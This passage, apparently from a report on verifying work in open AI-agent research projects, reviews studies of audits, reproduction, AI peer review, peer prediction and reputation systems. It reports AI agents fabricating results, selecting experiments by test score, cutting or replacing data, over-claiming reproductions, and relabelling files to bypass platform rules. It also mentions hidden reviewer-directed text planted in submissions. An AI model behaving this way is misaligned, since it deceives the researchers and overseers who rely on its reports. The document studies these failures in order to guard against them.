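*a* > *c* / ((*d* − *f*)(*G* + *L*)).

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested a language model as an auditor of automated research. Given the paper, logs and code, the model caught 78.3% of flawed projects but flagged 30.0% of sound ones. With those error rates and a penalty of 70, the shared project would have to audit about 21% of contributions to deter faking. Honest contributors would then lose about 3 per contribution on average, instead of earning 2, and would presumably leave. A project with an auditor this unreliable therefore needs a more careful second check before it penalises anyone. Given the paper alone, the model caught 47.0% of flawed projects and flagged 44.3% of sound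 ones, so even auditing every contribution would not deter faking.

### The luckiest of 1,000 experiments

Audits of this kind deter people who fake results on purpose, but a contributor can also report a false gain honestly. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes that do nothing, and the measured results vary randomly around the same mean, following a bell curve. A single result has only about a 1 in 1,450 chance of being at least 3.2 standard deviations (a measure of spread) better than the mean, so one that was would look like a real discovery. With 1,000 attempts, however, the chance of at least one such result is about 50%, and the best result is on average about 3.2 standard deviations better than the mean. If the standard deviation of the loss is 0.1%, the best change will appear to lower the loss by about 0.32%, even though it does nothing and the agent logged a real measurement.

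adlrocha reports that some gains from one of Karpathy's autoresearch sessions did not recur in the next, and quotes him as saying, "These things are fragile." Luck is the obvious explanation, though probably not the only one. An edit may help only in combination with other edits, or only on one kind of machine.

The remedy that takes the least compute is to repeat the winning run with new random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a run's random choices, such as the model's starting weights. A change that did well only by luck has no advantage in a new run, and its chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above the mean is 2.3%. Averaging four new runs also halves the random variation, which makes smaller real gains easier to detect.

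Rerunning an experiment with new random seeds won't expose a change that happens to suit the quirks of the validation text, because it will suit them in every run. To detect this, the project needs test data that no agent has seen. It also has to use that data sparingly, because agents can learn a little about it from every score the project reports.

If the project counts every attempt, it can require stronger evidence as the number of attempts grows. To keep the chance of any false discovery at about 5%, it should require a result 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for a single attempt, but about 3.9 for 1,000 attempts. The count has to cover the whole project, because if 100 operators each try ten useless changes and report their best, the project still receives the best of 1,000. Counting also depends on operators' honesty, since they can hide failed attempts that they ran on their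 own hardware. Checking results on fresh seeds or unseen data avoids this problem.

A project can also make agents commit to a plan before they measure anything. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), written by the developers of a research platform, describes how the platform blocks an experiment until the agent has frozen a plan that defines success. The developers saw agents work around such rules. When the software would not freeze a document, one agent saved it again with a label marking it as frozen. Another had to supply a numerical threshold for a historical question with nothing to measure, so it invented one. The first problem can be fixed by letting only the platform write the label, but software is much less able to check whether a plan makes sense.

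### Agents that repeat published research

To repeat somebody else's training run, a person or agent needs computing time and also has to install old software, find the data and work out details that the paper leaves out. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems for automated research and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run.

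Salunkhe and colleagues tested how well agents can reproduce published results. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result, a tolerance and a computing budget in advance. Four agents tried each paper once. No agent reproduced more than 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights, or 15% of those without code. A confirmed reproduction cost $66 on average, including the failed attempts.

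The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so these rates probably understate what the strongest agents can do. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was agent error or differences in seeds or hardware.

When an agent tries to reproduce a claimed result, a success is more informative than a failure. Suppose the agent reproduces 40% of true results and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. A success multiplies the odds that a claim is true by eight, while a failure cuts them by a little over a third. A project that rejected every claim the agent failed to reproduce would discard 60% of the true ones.

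The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but a separate language model that audited the logs and outputs confirmed 73. The agent running MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the auditor confirmed ten, so at least 33 of its claims failed the audit. The strongest agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, claimed only 19, but the auditor confirmed 27. The auditor can be wrong too, but its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of three human graders.

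In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face helped organise an open version of this exercise, in which anyone could set a coding agent to work on papers from another conference, ICML. Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or about 11%. Some of these teams may have tested a claim at different scales, but the conflicts show why one agent's verdict shouldn't be treated as final.

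According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers told the automated judge to distrust each logbook's self-assessment, and they rechecked every claimed falsification. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* says that the leaderboard is only a starting point for awarding prizes and that organisers read the logbooks before confirming the winners.

A smaller study had much better results. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) designed a workflow that turns each claim the agent selects into a target and requires recorded evidence for it. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of their work, reports that 12 runs on four papers matched all 158 targets. However, repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and varied in numerical accuracy. The perfect score may therefore depend partly on what each run counted as a target.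 Salunkhe and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the targets themselves.

### Laboratory findings

Software can check the instrument files and calculations from a laboratory experiment, but confirming the finding takes another experiment. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) cites as a warning the published correction of a well-known result in automated materials research. Compounds that the original paper had called novel were new to a prediction platform, but not necessarily to science, and one had been in the training data.

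They also write that, as of July 2026, no AI system had made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help. Laboratories have confirmed some of the agents' ideas, including designs for small antibodies that bind to coronavirus variants, but people ran the experiments. An open project should probably treat an agent's laboratory claims as proposals until an independent laboratory has tested them.

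### How often do research agents make false claims?

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by hidden rules, so that the models could not have seen it in training. Mo cites this evaluation and reports that the systems had all four faults the researchers looked for. But Luo and colleagues report that neither system trained on the test data, and they found no deliberate misuse of metrics.

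The researchers did find that both The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory let test scores influence which experiment to report. Each system chose among five versions of an experiment, ranked by how well they did on training and validation data. When the test scores followed the same order, The AI Scientist v2 chose the top-ranked version 82% of the time and never chose the bottom-ranked one. When the researchers reversed only the test scores, it chose the top-ranked version 31.5% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. When a system selects an experiment by its test score, the reported score is no longer a fair measurement, because the selection favors lucky results.

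The systems also chose test problems poorly. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four datasets on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets 47% of the time when it had access to the best earlier scores, compared with 18% when it didn't.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues put wrong labels into the test data, so honest work could score only about 70% or 80%. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and three of those runs reported 100%. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention the change in data. Agent Laboratory did much the same in two runs, and in one of them it logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. These look more like shortcuts than attempts to deceive, but they would still mislead a reader of the papers.

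The highest fabrication rate in recent papers comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), whose abstract says that coding agents give fabricated or invalid results "in 80% of the cases". *Research-Native by Construction* repeats the figure as 80% of agent runs in the benchmark. The benchmark has 201 tasks, but the researchers tested the experimental stage on only ten. One agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a model from early 2025), did all ten, and an AI judge found made-up or placeholder data in eight. With a sample this small, the true rate for that agent could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

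Chen and colleagues report that the agent often ran into an error or missing software and then made up results to fill the gap, even when its instructions forbade it. A project could reduce the pressure to do this by accepting "the experiment failed" as a complete submission.

Salunkhe and colleagues cite another figure from MLReplicate, a benchmark covering 45 papers written by six automated research systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of the papers, and 59% of the human reviews of those ten reported fabricated or unsupported claims. This is a percentage of reviews, not papers, and some of the unsupported claims may not have been invented.

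*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,944 runs, most of them with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which found that none reached outside the isolated environment or looked at the benchmark's answers. But an agent can also get things wrong by disregarding its own data, which the analysis of 25,000 runs found in 68% of the records it examined.

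| Figure | What it counts | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | Tasks in which one agent used made-up or placeholder data | A language model |
| 59% | Reviews of ten AI-written papers that found fabricated or unsupported claims | Human reviewers |
| 5 of 20 | Runs in which The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the data | Luo and colleagues |
| At least 33 of 43 | Reproductions claimed by the MiniMax-M2.7 agent that failed an audit | A language model |
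| 0 of 2,944 | Runs that left the isolated environment or looked at the answers | An audit of the runs |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also come from tests in which researchers controlled the agents' instructions. Operators in an open project would have their own goals, and the rate of false claims there could be higher or lower.

### When the verifier is wrong

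Verifiers have bugs too, and an agent that searches hard for a high score may exploit one even if nobody tells it to cheat. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) notes a related risk in machine-learning experiments, where agents may improve a metric at the expense of the experiment's validity. The project should therefore run the verifier itself, on a machine that contributors can't alter, and decide what counts as success before any results arrive.

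The project should store the raw submission, the logs and the verifier version with each accepted result. When somebody finds a fault in the verifier, the project can then fix it and recheck everything it has accepted. Without those records, it would have to trust the old verdicts or ask contributors to repeat work they may no longer have.

Results that many agents want to build on are worth checking with a second verifier. Different people should write it, preferably using a different method, because two programs that share a mistaken assumption can accept the same wrong result. Unusually large improvements also deserve a closer look, since they may come from a flaw in the test rather than a real advance.

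Finally, a verifier must be able to return "undecided". The platform in *Research-Native by Construction* checks mathematical derivations and can label a step as verified, supported by numerical tests, inconclusive or failed. The paper reports that treating inconclusive steps as failures led the model to overturn correct steps.

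## Who can review work that no machine can check?

A verifier can confirm that an edit to a training script lowers the loss by 2%, but a judge has to decide whether the edit is new, whether 2% is worth having, whether the contributor's explanation is right, and whether a different experiment would have been more informative. Developers often don't say who or what does this judging. They report a method for checking novelty in only 38% of the 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined.

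Human experts often disagree about these questions too. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer agreed 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So an AI reviewer can disagree with experts fairly often and still be about as good as another expert.

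### How well AI reviewers' scores match people's

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, had AI agents as both lead authors and reviewers. Some of its organisers later built EinsteinArena. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete papers. Three AI reviewers scored every paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

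| AI reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The average correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini was far more lenient than the others. It called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper showed only its favourable results. A project can correct for consistent leniency by subtracting each reviewer's average score. Without that correction, a submission reviewed only by Gemini would score almost two points higher, on average, than if only GPT-5 had reviewed it.

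Nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers turned away, because no human expert read the other 174. Some faults could be found without a reviewer's judgment. The organisers' software searched for every cited reference and flagged at least one as possibly invented in 142 of the 253 papers.

Newer models can tell good papers from bad ones to some extent. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as talks, a greater honour. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none separated talks from posters. The human reviewers did, but the comparison favours them because their scores had helped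 decide which papers became talks. Gemini was again lenient, and its median score for rejected papers was as high as the other models' median for accepted ones.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) reports a similar ability to predict decisions. Given one accepted and one rejected ICLR paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time. Its scores were also closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer's were. This closeness is limited evidence of good judgment, because a reviewer who gives every paper a middling score will rarely be far from the average, and Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models use a narrower range of scores than people do.

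How well an AI reviewer separates strong papers from weak ones depends heavily on the model. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher, while the Llama and Qwen models gave almost every paper about 7.9.

### Novelty is harder

Bao and colleagues had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then asked the papers' authors to rate them. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. None of the AI judges they tested gave ratings that correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. When the judges had to choose the more novel of two hypotheses, they did about as well as chance.

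These judges ran on models from 2025, and the scientists were biased too, as they were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. But studies from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six models as judges of novelty and found their verdicts unstable. Literature search, longer reasoning and a dedicated judge gave limited help. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas and found that they often reasoned much as experts do but reached the wrong verdict. A persuasive explanation is therefore poor evidence that an AI reviewer has judged novelty correctly.

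AI judges may also overrate what other models write. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with questions reconstructed from published computer-science papers. The AI judges tended to prefer the models' questions, while human experts preferred the ones from the papers. Part of the judges' preference comes from the scoring, which set the best of five generated questions against a single question from the paper. If all six were equally good and there were no ties, a generated question would come first five times out of six. But the scoring can't explain why the experts chose differently. The experts complained that many generated questions were too narrow, which the AI judges mostly flagged only when asked about narrowness specifically.

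Two remedies follow from this work. A project can ask its AI reviewers separate questions about scope, prior work and design instead of asking for one novelty score. If it has enough expert ratings, it can also train a judge model on them. Bao and colleagues trained one that correctly predicted, 69% of the time, which of two hypotheses a biologist would find more novel.

### Finding faults and weighing them

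AI reviewers are much better at finding particular faults. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' original reviewers and others from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% of the agents'. But the agents' correct criticisms tended to be more important. Overall, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human reviewer's.

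Each agent could make at most five criticisms, while people had no limit. Kim and colleagues regard this as a stricter standard for the agents, but it could also have helped the agents by leading them to leave out minor points such as typos.

The agents read submitted code and checked statistical assumptions, which people often skip for lack of time. Their most common weakness was not knowing what is normal in a field. One agent criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing calibration details that researchers at CERN keep within the collaboration. Agents also criticised papers for leaving out things that were there.

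A larger trial had similar results. The AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review, for under a dollar per paper. The reviews contained no scores and replaced no human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than human ones at spotting technical errors, but more likely to overemphasise minor issues. Among the committee members who answered, 49% said the AI review had missed something that a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, so these percentages may not represent everyone in the trial.

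Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, show what can go wrong when an agent finds the faults in its own work but misjudges how serious they are. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so that no agent could look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's input data has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

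The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and produced two complete papers. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Both attempts ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, so checks for fabrication would not have caught these problems.

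Each agent could consult three outside reviewing tools and a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The separate reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and its reports contained many of the objections that the authors later raised. But the serious objections were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents responded to the serious ones by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. One of the outside tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. An open project that lets contributors attach AI reviews of their own work should expect them to choose the most favorable reviews.

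Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because one that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

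### Who wrote it, and what it asks for

An AI reviewer may favour work by its own model. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models gave higher ratings to text they had written. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers overrated papers by AI authors in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models share a preference for model-written text, but detects no extra preference for their own.

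If each model favours its own writing, a project can assign submissions to reviewers that run on other models, but this won't help if all models favour the same kind of prose. Where agents write nearly everything, a shared preference raises most scores by similar amounts and has little effect on the ranking, but it could still put a careful human contributor at a disadvantage.

Submissions can also contain text meant for the reviewer, such as a hidden request for a good score. Agents4Science scanned for such text, found it in two papers and accepted neither. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on papers with such text added, and some changed their scores much more than others. One of the more resistant systems used a final judge that never saw the added text. Another compared the paper's text with an image of the page, where the addition was invisible. A project can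 use both defences, and it should never treat anything in a submission as an instruction.

### Why ten reviewers may be worth two

Since AI reviews are so cheap, a project might hope to make up for poor judgement by collecting many of them. This works only as far as the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer's score differs from the right one by an error with variance σ² (a measure of spread), and that the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *r*. The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of

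σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With independent reviewers it would be σ²/*n*. Correlated reviewers are therefore worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Ten reviewers with *r* = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many more the project adds, the value never exceeds 1/*r*.

| Error correlation *r* | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
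| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In this formula, *r* is the correlation between reviewers' errors. It should be lower than the 0.48 correlation between their scores at Agents4Science, because good reviewers agree partly by recognising the same good papers. If *r* were 0.48, the three reviewers would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, so the true number of equivalent reviewers is probably somewhat higher.

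The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero. If every reviewer gives fluent prose an extra point, averaging a thousand reviews won't remove it. If a rule accepts any paper with enough favourable reviews from agents, raising the required number can therefore make the rule look stricter without making it much more reliable.

### Different models, blind judgements and critics

By this formula, variety matters more than numbers. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.5 independent ones, more than ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.8 are worth. The evidence suggests that using models from different companies, the obvious way to get variety, helps less than one might hope.

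Kim and colleagues used models from three companies and paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human reviewers and about 5% for an AI and a human, so adding a person did more for variety than adding another model. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made, and three together raised 46%. If AI reviewers found points independently, three would have covered 61% and two would have covered 47%, so the three models together did about as well as two independent ones. These estimates for independent reviewers are somewhat high, because some faults are easier to spot than others and even independent reviewers would often notice the same ones. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company produce more similar ideas than models from different companies.

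Having reviewers write down their judgements before seeing anyone else's keeps one reviewer's mistake from influencing the rest, but it can't remove an error they all share. The evidence for these blind first judgements is indirect. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests gave too much weight to a favourable verdict once they had seen it, and groups of agents often settle on what most members already believe. None of these studies compares AI reviewers who judge blind with those who don't, although that would be an easy experiment.

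An assigned critic's job is to argue against a submission. ClawdLab gives some of its agents this role. One reason to assign it explicitly is that Bao and colleagues found that every model they tested proposed "no effect" hypotheses less often than people do. AAAI's system included a stage that criticised the draft review and then revised it. The whole system caught more planted errors than a model that simply wrote a review, but it also had separate stages for correctness and design, plus tools for running code, so the critic's own contribution is unknown.

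A critic that always objects doesn't help a project tell good submissions from bad ones. The project could test its critics by occasionally giving them work that experts already consider excellent. It could also limit each critic to its most serious objection and require the contributor to answer with new evidence or a changed design. Nobody seems to have tried this limit, but it would address the failure in Kirgis and colleagues' tests, where serious objections got lost among small ones.

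### One liar and one witness

Reviewers also depend on what others tell them, and Anthropic tested this in two experiments published in August 2026. In one, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied about things that mattered. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough for it to notice which scout kept contradicting the others. As the scout lied more often, the share of correct decisions fell to about 62% for agents running Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

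The other is the divided-facts experiment from the opening section. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups running Mythos 5 usually chose correctly, but groups running other models did so less than half the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

Making agents more sceptical of a source that contradicts the rest would reduce the first failure, but it would also lead them to ignore more honest sources. In the divided-facts experiment, the member who contradicts the rest may be the only one who knows the decisive fact. Suppose an agent hears three reports that agree and a fourth that contradicts them, and sides with the lone source in a share *t* of such cases. It will be right in a share *t* of the cases where that source is honest, and in 1 − *t* of the cases where that source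 is lying. If both kinds of case are equally common, the agent is right half the time whatever *t* is, so making it more sceptical doesn't improve its overall accuracy.

The agent can do better only by learning which kind of source it is dealing with. A record of past reports helps, and so does evidence that others can inspect. If nine reviewers like a paper and the tenth writes that some of the test data also appears in the training data, the project should compare the two files rather than take a vote. If blind reviewers submit only verdicts, each verdict may rest on the same misleading shared facts. If they also list the facts behind their verdicts, one agent or person can read all the lists together and will be in the same position as the single agent that nearly always chose correctly.

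### Paying reviewers when nobody knows the answer

A project that pays for reviews may never find out whether a submission was important, so a reviewer could write "important" without reading anything and collect the fee. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays each reviewer according to how their report relates to other reviewers' reports on the same work.

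Suppose 10% of submissions are important, and two reviewers each form the right impression 80% of the time, independently of each other. For 1,000 submissions, their honest impressions will on average be:

| | Second reviewer: important | Second reviewer: unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: important | 100 | 160 |
| First reviewer: unimportant | 160 | 580 |

Paying 1 for every match would encourage lying. Of the 260 submissions the first reviewer considers important, the second agrees on only 100, so the first would earn more by calling them all unimportant.

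Peer prediction corrects this by giving a larger reward for a match on the rarer answer. Suppose a match on "important" earns 3 and a match on "unimportant" earns 1. A reviewer who finds a submission important then expects 3 × 100/260, or 1.15, for saying so and 160/260, or 0.62, for calling it unimportant. A reviewer who finds it unimportant expects 580/740, or 0.78, for saying so and 3 × 160/740, or 0.65, for calling it important. In both cases the honest answer has the higher expected reward, provided the other reviewer is honest, even though nobody ever learns which submissions were important.

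But the reviewers can also agree on an answer that carries no information. Honest reviewers earn an average of 0.88 per submission under this scheme. If both always write "important" without reading, they each earn 3 per submission, and neither would gain by stopping alone.

A later variant removes this particular temptation. It pays 1 when two reviewers agree about the same submission and takes away 1 when their reports on two different submissions agree. Reviewers who always give the same answer earn nothing, while honest ones earn about 0.065 on average. The project can multiply all payments by any number if this is too small.

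Reviewers can still coordinate on something irrelevant. Suppose half of all submissions are longer than ten pages, and both reviewers call the long ones important and the rest unimportant. Their reports always match on the same submission and match half the time on different submissions, so they earn 0.5, nearly eight times as much as honest reviewers. People would have to arrange this in advance, but agents that run on the same model may do it without any arrangement because they favour the same style of writing. Peer prediction would then reward them for their correlated errors. A project that uses peer prediction should pair reviewers that run on different models and compare some of their reports with an expert's own judgement, which again takes human time.

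### Where to spend human attention

Mo proposes three levels of review. Software checks everything, people look at random samples and flagged items, and high-stakes claims get a full human review. Among the flagged items, it makes sense to start with those on which AI reviewers disagree, because a person's decision there affects the outcome, which it wouldn't if the reviewers had already agreed on the correct verdict.

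Having people settle only the disputes isn't enough, however. Suppose each of two AI reviewers is wrong about 20% of 1,000 submissions. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 320 submissions and are both wrong about 40. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree about only 160 but are both wrong about 120. People would have half as many disputes to settle, but three times as many mistakes would get through unnoticed. A low rate of disagreement can mean that the reviewers are good or that they make the same mistakes.

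People can tell these apart by reading random samples, which should include work that the AI reviewers rejected. If the Agents4Science experts had also read 20 or 30 of the papers that scored below 4, the organisers would have some idea of what their reviewers had missed. Small samples give only rough answers. If people read 50 randomly chosen rejections and find nothing good, as many as 6% of all rejections could still be good work. But the project can combine its samples from week to week, and it can use the same judgements to check critics, correct for leniency and test whether paid reviewers are reading what they review.

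Full reviews will always be rare. Kirgis and colleagues chose graders who had spent months on the same questions, and say that grading in this depth takes days, which is one reason they studied only two papers. A project can decide which claims deserve a full review by multiplying the chance that a claim is wrong by the number of agents likely to build on it. A claim with a 5% chance of being wrong that 200 agents will use misleads ten agents on average, while a claim with a 50% chance of being wrong that two agents will use misleads one. The expert should therefore review the first claim, even though it is more likely to be right.

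## Can reputation separate reliable agents from unreliable ones?

Reviewers can use their time better if they know whose work needs the closest look. A contributor whose last 50 patches worked is probably more reliable than a stranger, and a reputation system turns that intuition into a rule. For the rule to work, a contributor's record has to predict how their next contribution will turn out, and losing a good record has to leave them worse off.

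A common way to summarise a record is the beta score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed for online reputation in 2002. For a contributor with *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, it is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Suppose an agent's reputation score is its number of good outcomes plus one, divided by its total outcomes plus two. An agent with nine good outcomes and one bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83. A newcomer scores 1/2, and a single success raises that to 2/3. An agent with two good outcomes and eight bad ones scores 0.25, but it can return to 0.5 by opening a new account. Any agent below 0.5 gains by doing this, so a low score is useful to the project only until the agent abandons the account.

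A project can make this less attractive by starting newcomers at *b*, the share of newcomers' contributions that are sound, instead of at 0.5. The score becomes (*r* + 2*b*) / (*r* + *s* + 2). If *b* is 5%, a newcomer starts at 0.05, and someone with nine good outcomes and one bad one still scores 0.76. Only people who score below 0.05 now gain from a new account. But an excellent programmer with no record also starts at 0.05.

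The score also depends on what the project counts as a good outcome. If every merged pull request counts equally, an agent can build a good record by correcting spelling mistakes, and a patch that breaks something a month later still counts in its favour. One scheme for wikis instead credits authors when later authors keep their changes. It also limits what an author can gain to the reputation of those later authors, so a group of fake accounts cannot raise one another to a high score without doing useful work.

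### Why newcomers have to pay

A community that lets people change names freely may have no better option than to start everyone with a low reputation, even though this seems unfair. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled such a community as a large population that pairs off at random in every round. If both members of a pair cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Everyone can see the history attached to every name.

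When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and the threat keeps nearly everyone honest. But if players can change names whenever they like, a player can cheat, collect the payoff of 2, and return in the next round as a newcomer. Preventing this requires newcomers to be worse off than established members by at least as much as a player gains by cheating.

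In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate while established members sometimes cheat them. If a share α of the population is replaced in each round, the average loss is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would earn, or about 5% at a turnover of 10% and 14% at a turnover of 25%. They prove that in a large population where people make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. For instance, if everyone trusted newcomers but stopped cooperating as soon as anybody cheated, one prankster or one mistaken keypress would end cooperation for everyone.

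In an open project, dues might mean waiting longer for a review, taking only small tasks or supplying extra evidence. In the model, dues are least wasteful when they benefit the established members. Asking a newcomer to replicate an accepted result or write a missing test is therefore better than making them wait a month, which delays the newcomer and helps nobody.

The dues deter only people who plan to come back. Most accounts in Raskin and colleagues' sample of slop sent one labelled pull request, and someone who will never use an account again has little reason to protect its reputation. Friedman and Resnick's proof also assumes that less than 30% of the population leaves in each round, but an open project may have much higher turnover.

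### One operator, many accounts

An operator can also use several accounts at once. This undermines replication and voting, which help only if the participants are separate people or machines. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave the attack its name, concludes that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a computer network can tell whether two unfamiliar accounts belong to different parties only under conditions that no large system meets.

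A project can test accounts by making each one do work that a single machine could not do twice. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest participant the project wants to admit can still pass as 1,000 participants. The project also has to test all the accounts at the same moment, because otherwise the attacker can use one machine to pass the test repeatedly. EinsteinArena's entry puzzle has this weakness. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, one machine can open 8,640 accounts in a day. A harder puzzle would reduce that number but would also slow down every honest participant with a cheap computer.

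Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs vouches from ten members, ten dishonest members can admit as many fake accounts as they like. Even a lone attacker can get several accounts admitted if members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can pass ten members' tests under one name, another ten members' tests under a second name, and so on up to 100 names.

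Moltbook, the social network for agents, shows how many accounts people can create when nothing limits registration. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, which found the site's database open to the public, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 per owner. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop, and people could post as agents with a short script. Weidener and colleagues note that a researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, so the number of agents per owner is probably very uneven.

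Moltbook asked owners to log in through the social network X, which gave it some information about who they were, but it didn't limit how many agents each owner could register. It also ranked posts by votes, so if each account has one vote, an owner with 1,000 agents can outvote 900 people with one agent each. The number of registered agents was also a poor guide to activity. One study that Weidener and colleagues reviewed found that about 39,000 posts came from 14,490 agents, roughly 1% of the registered total, though the study did not collect everything on the site.

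### Trust that starts from known accounts

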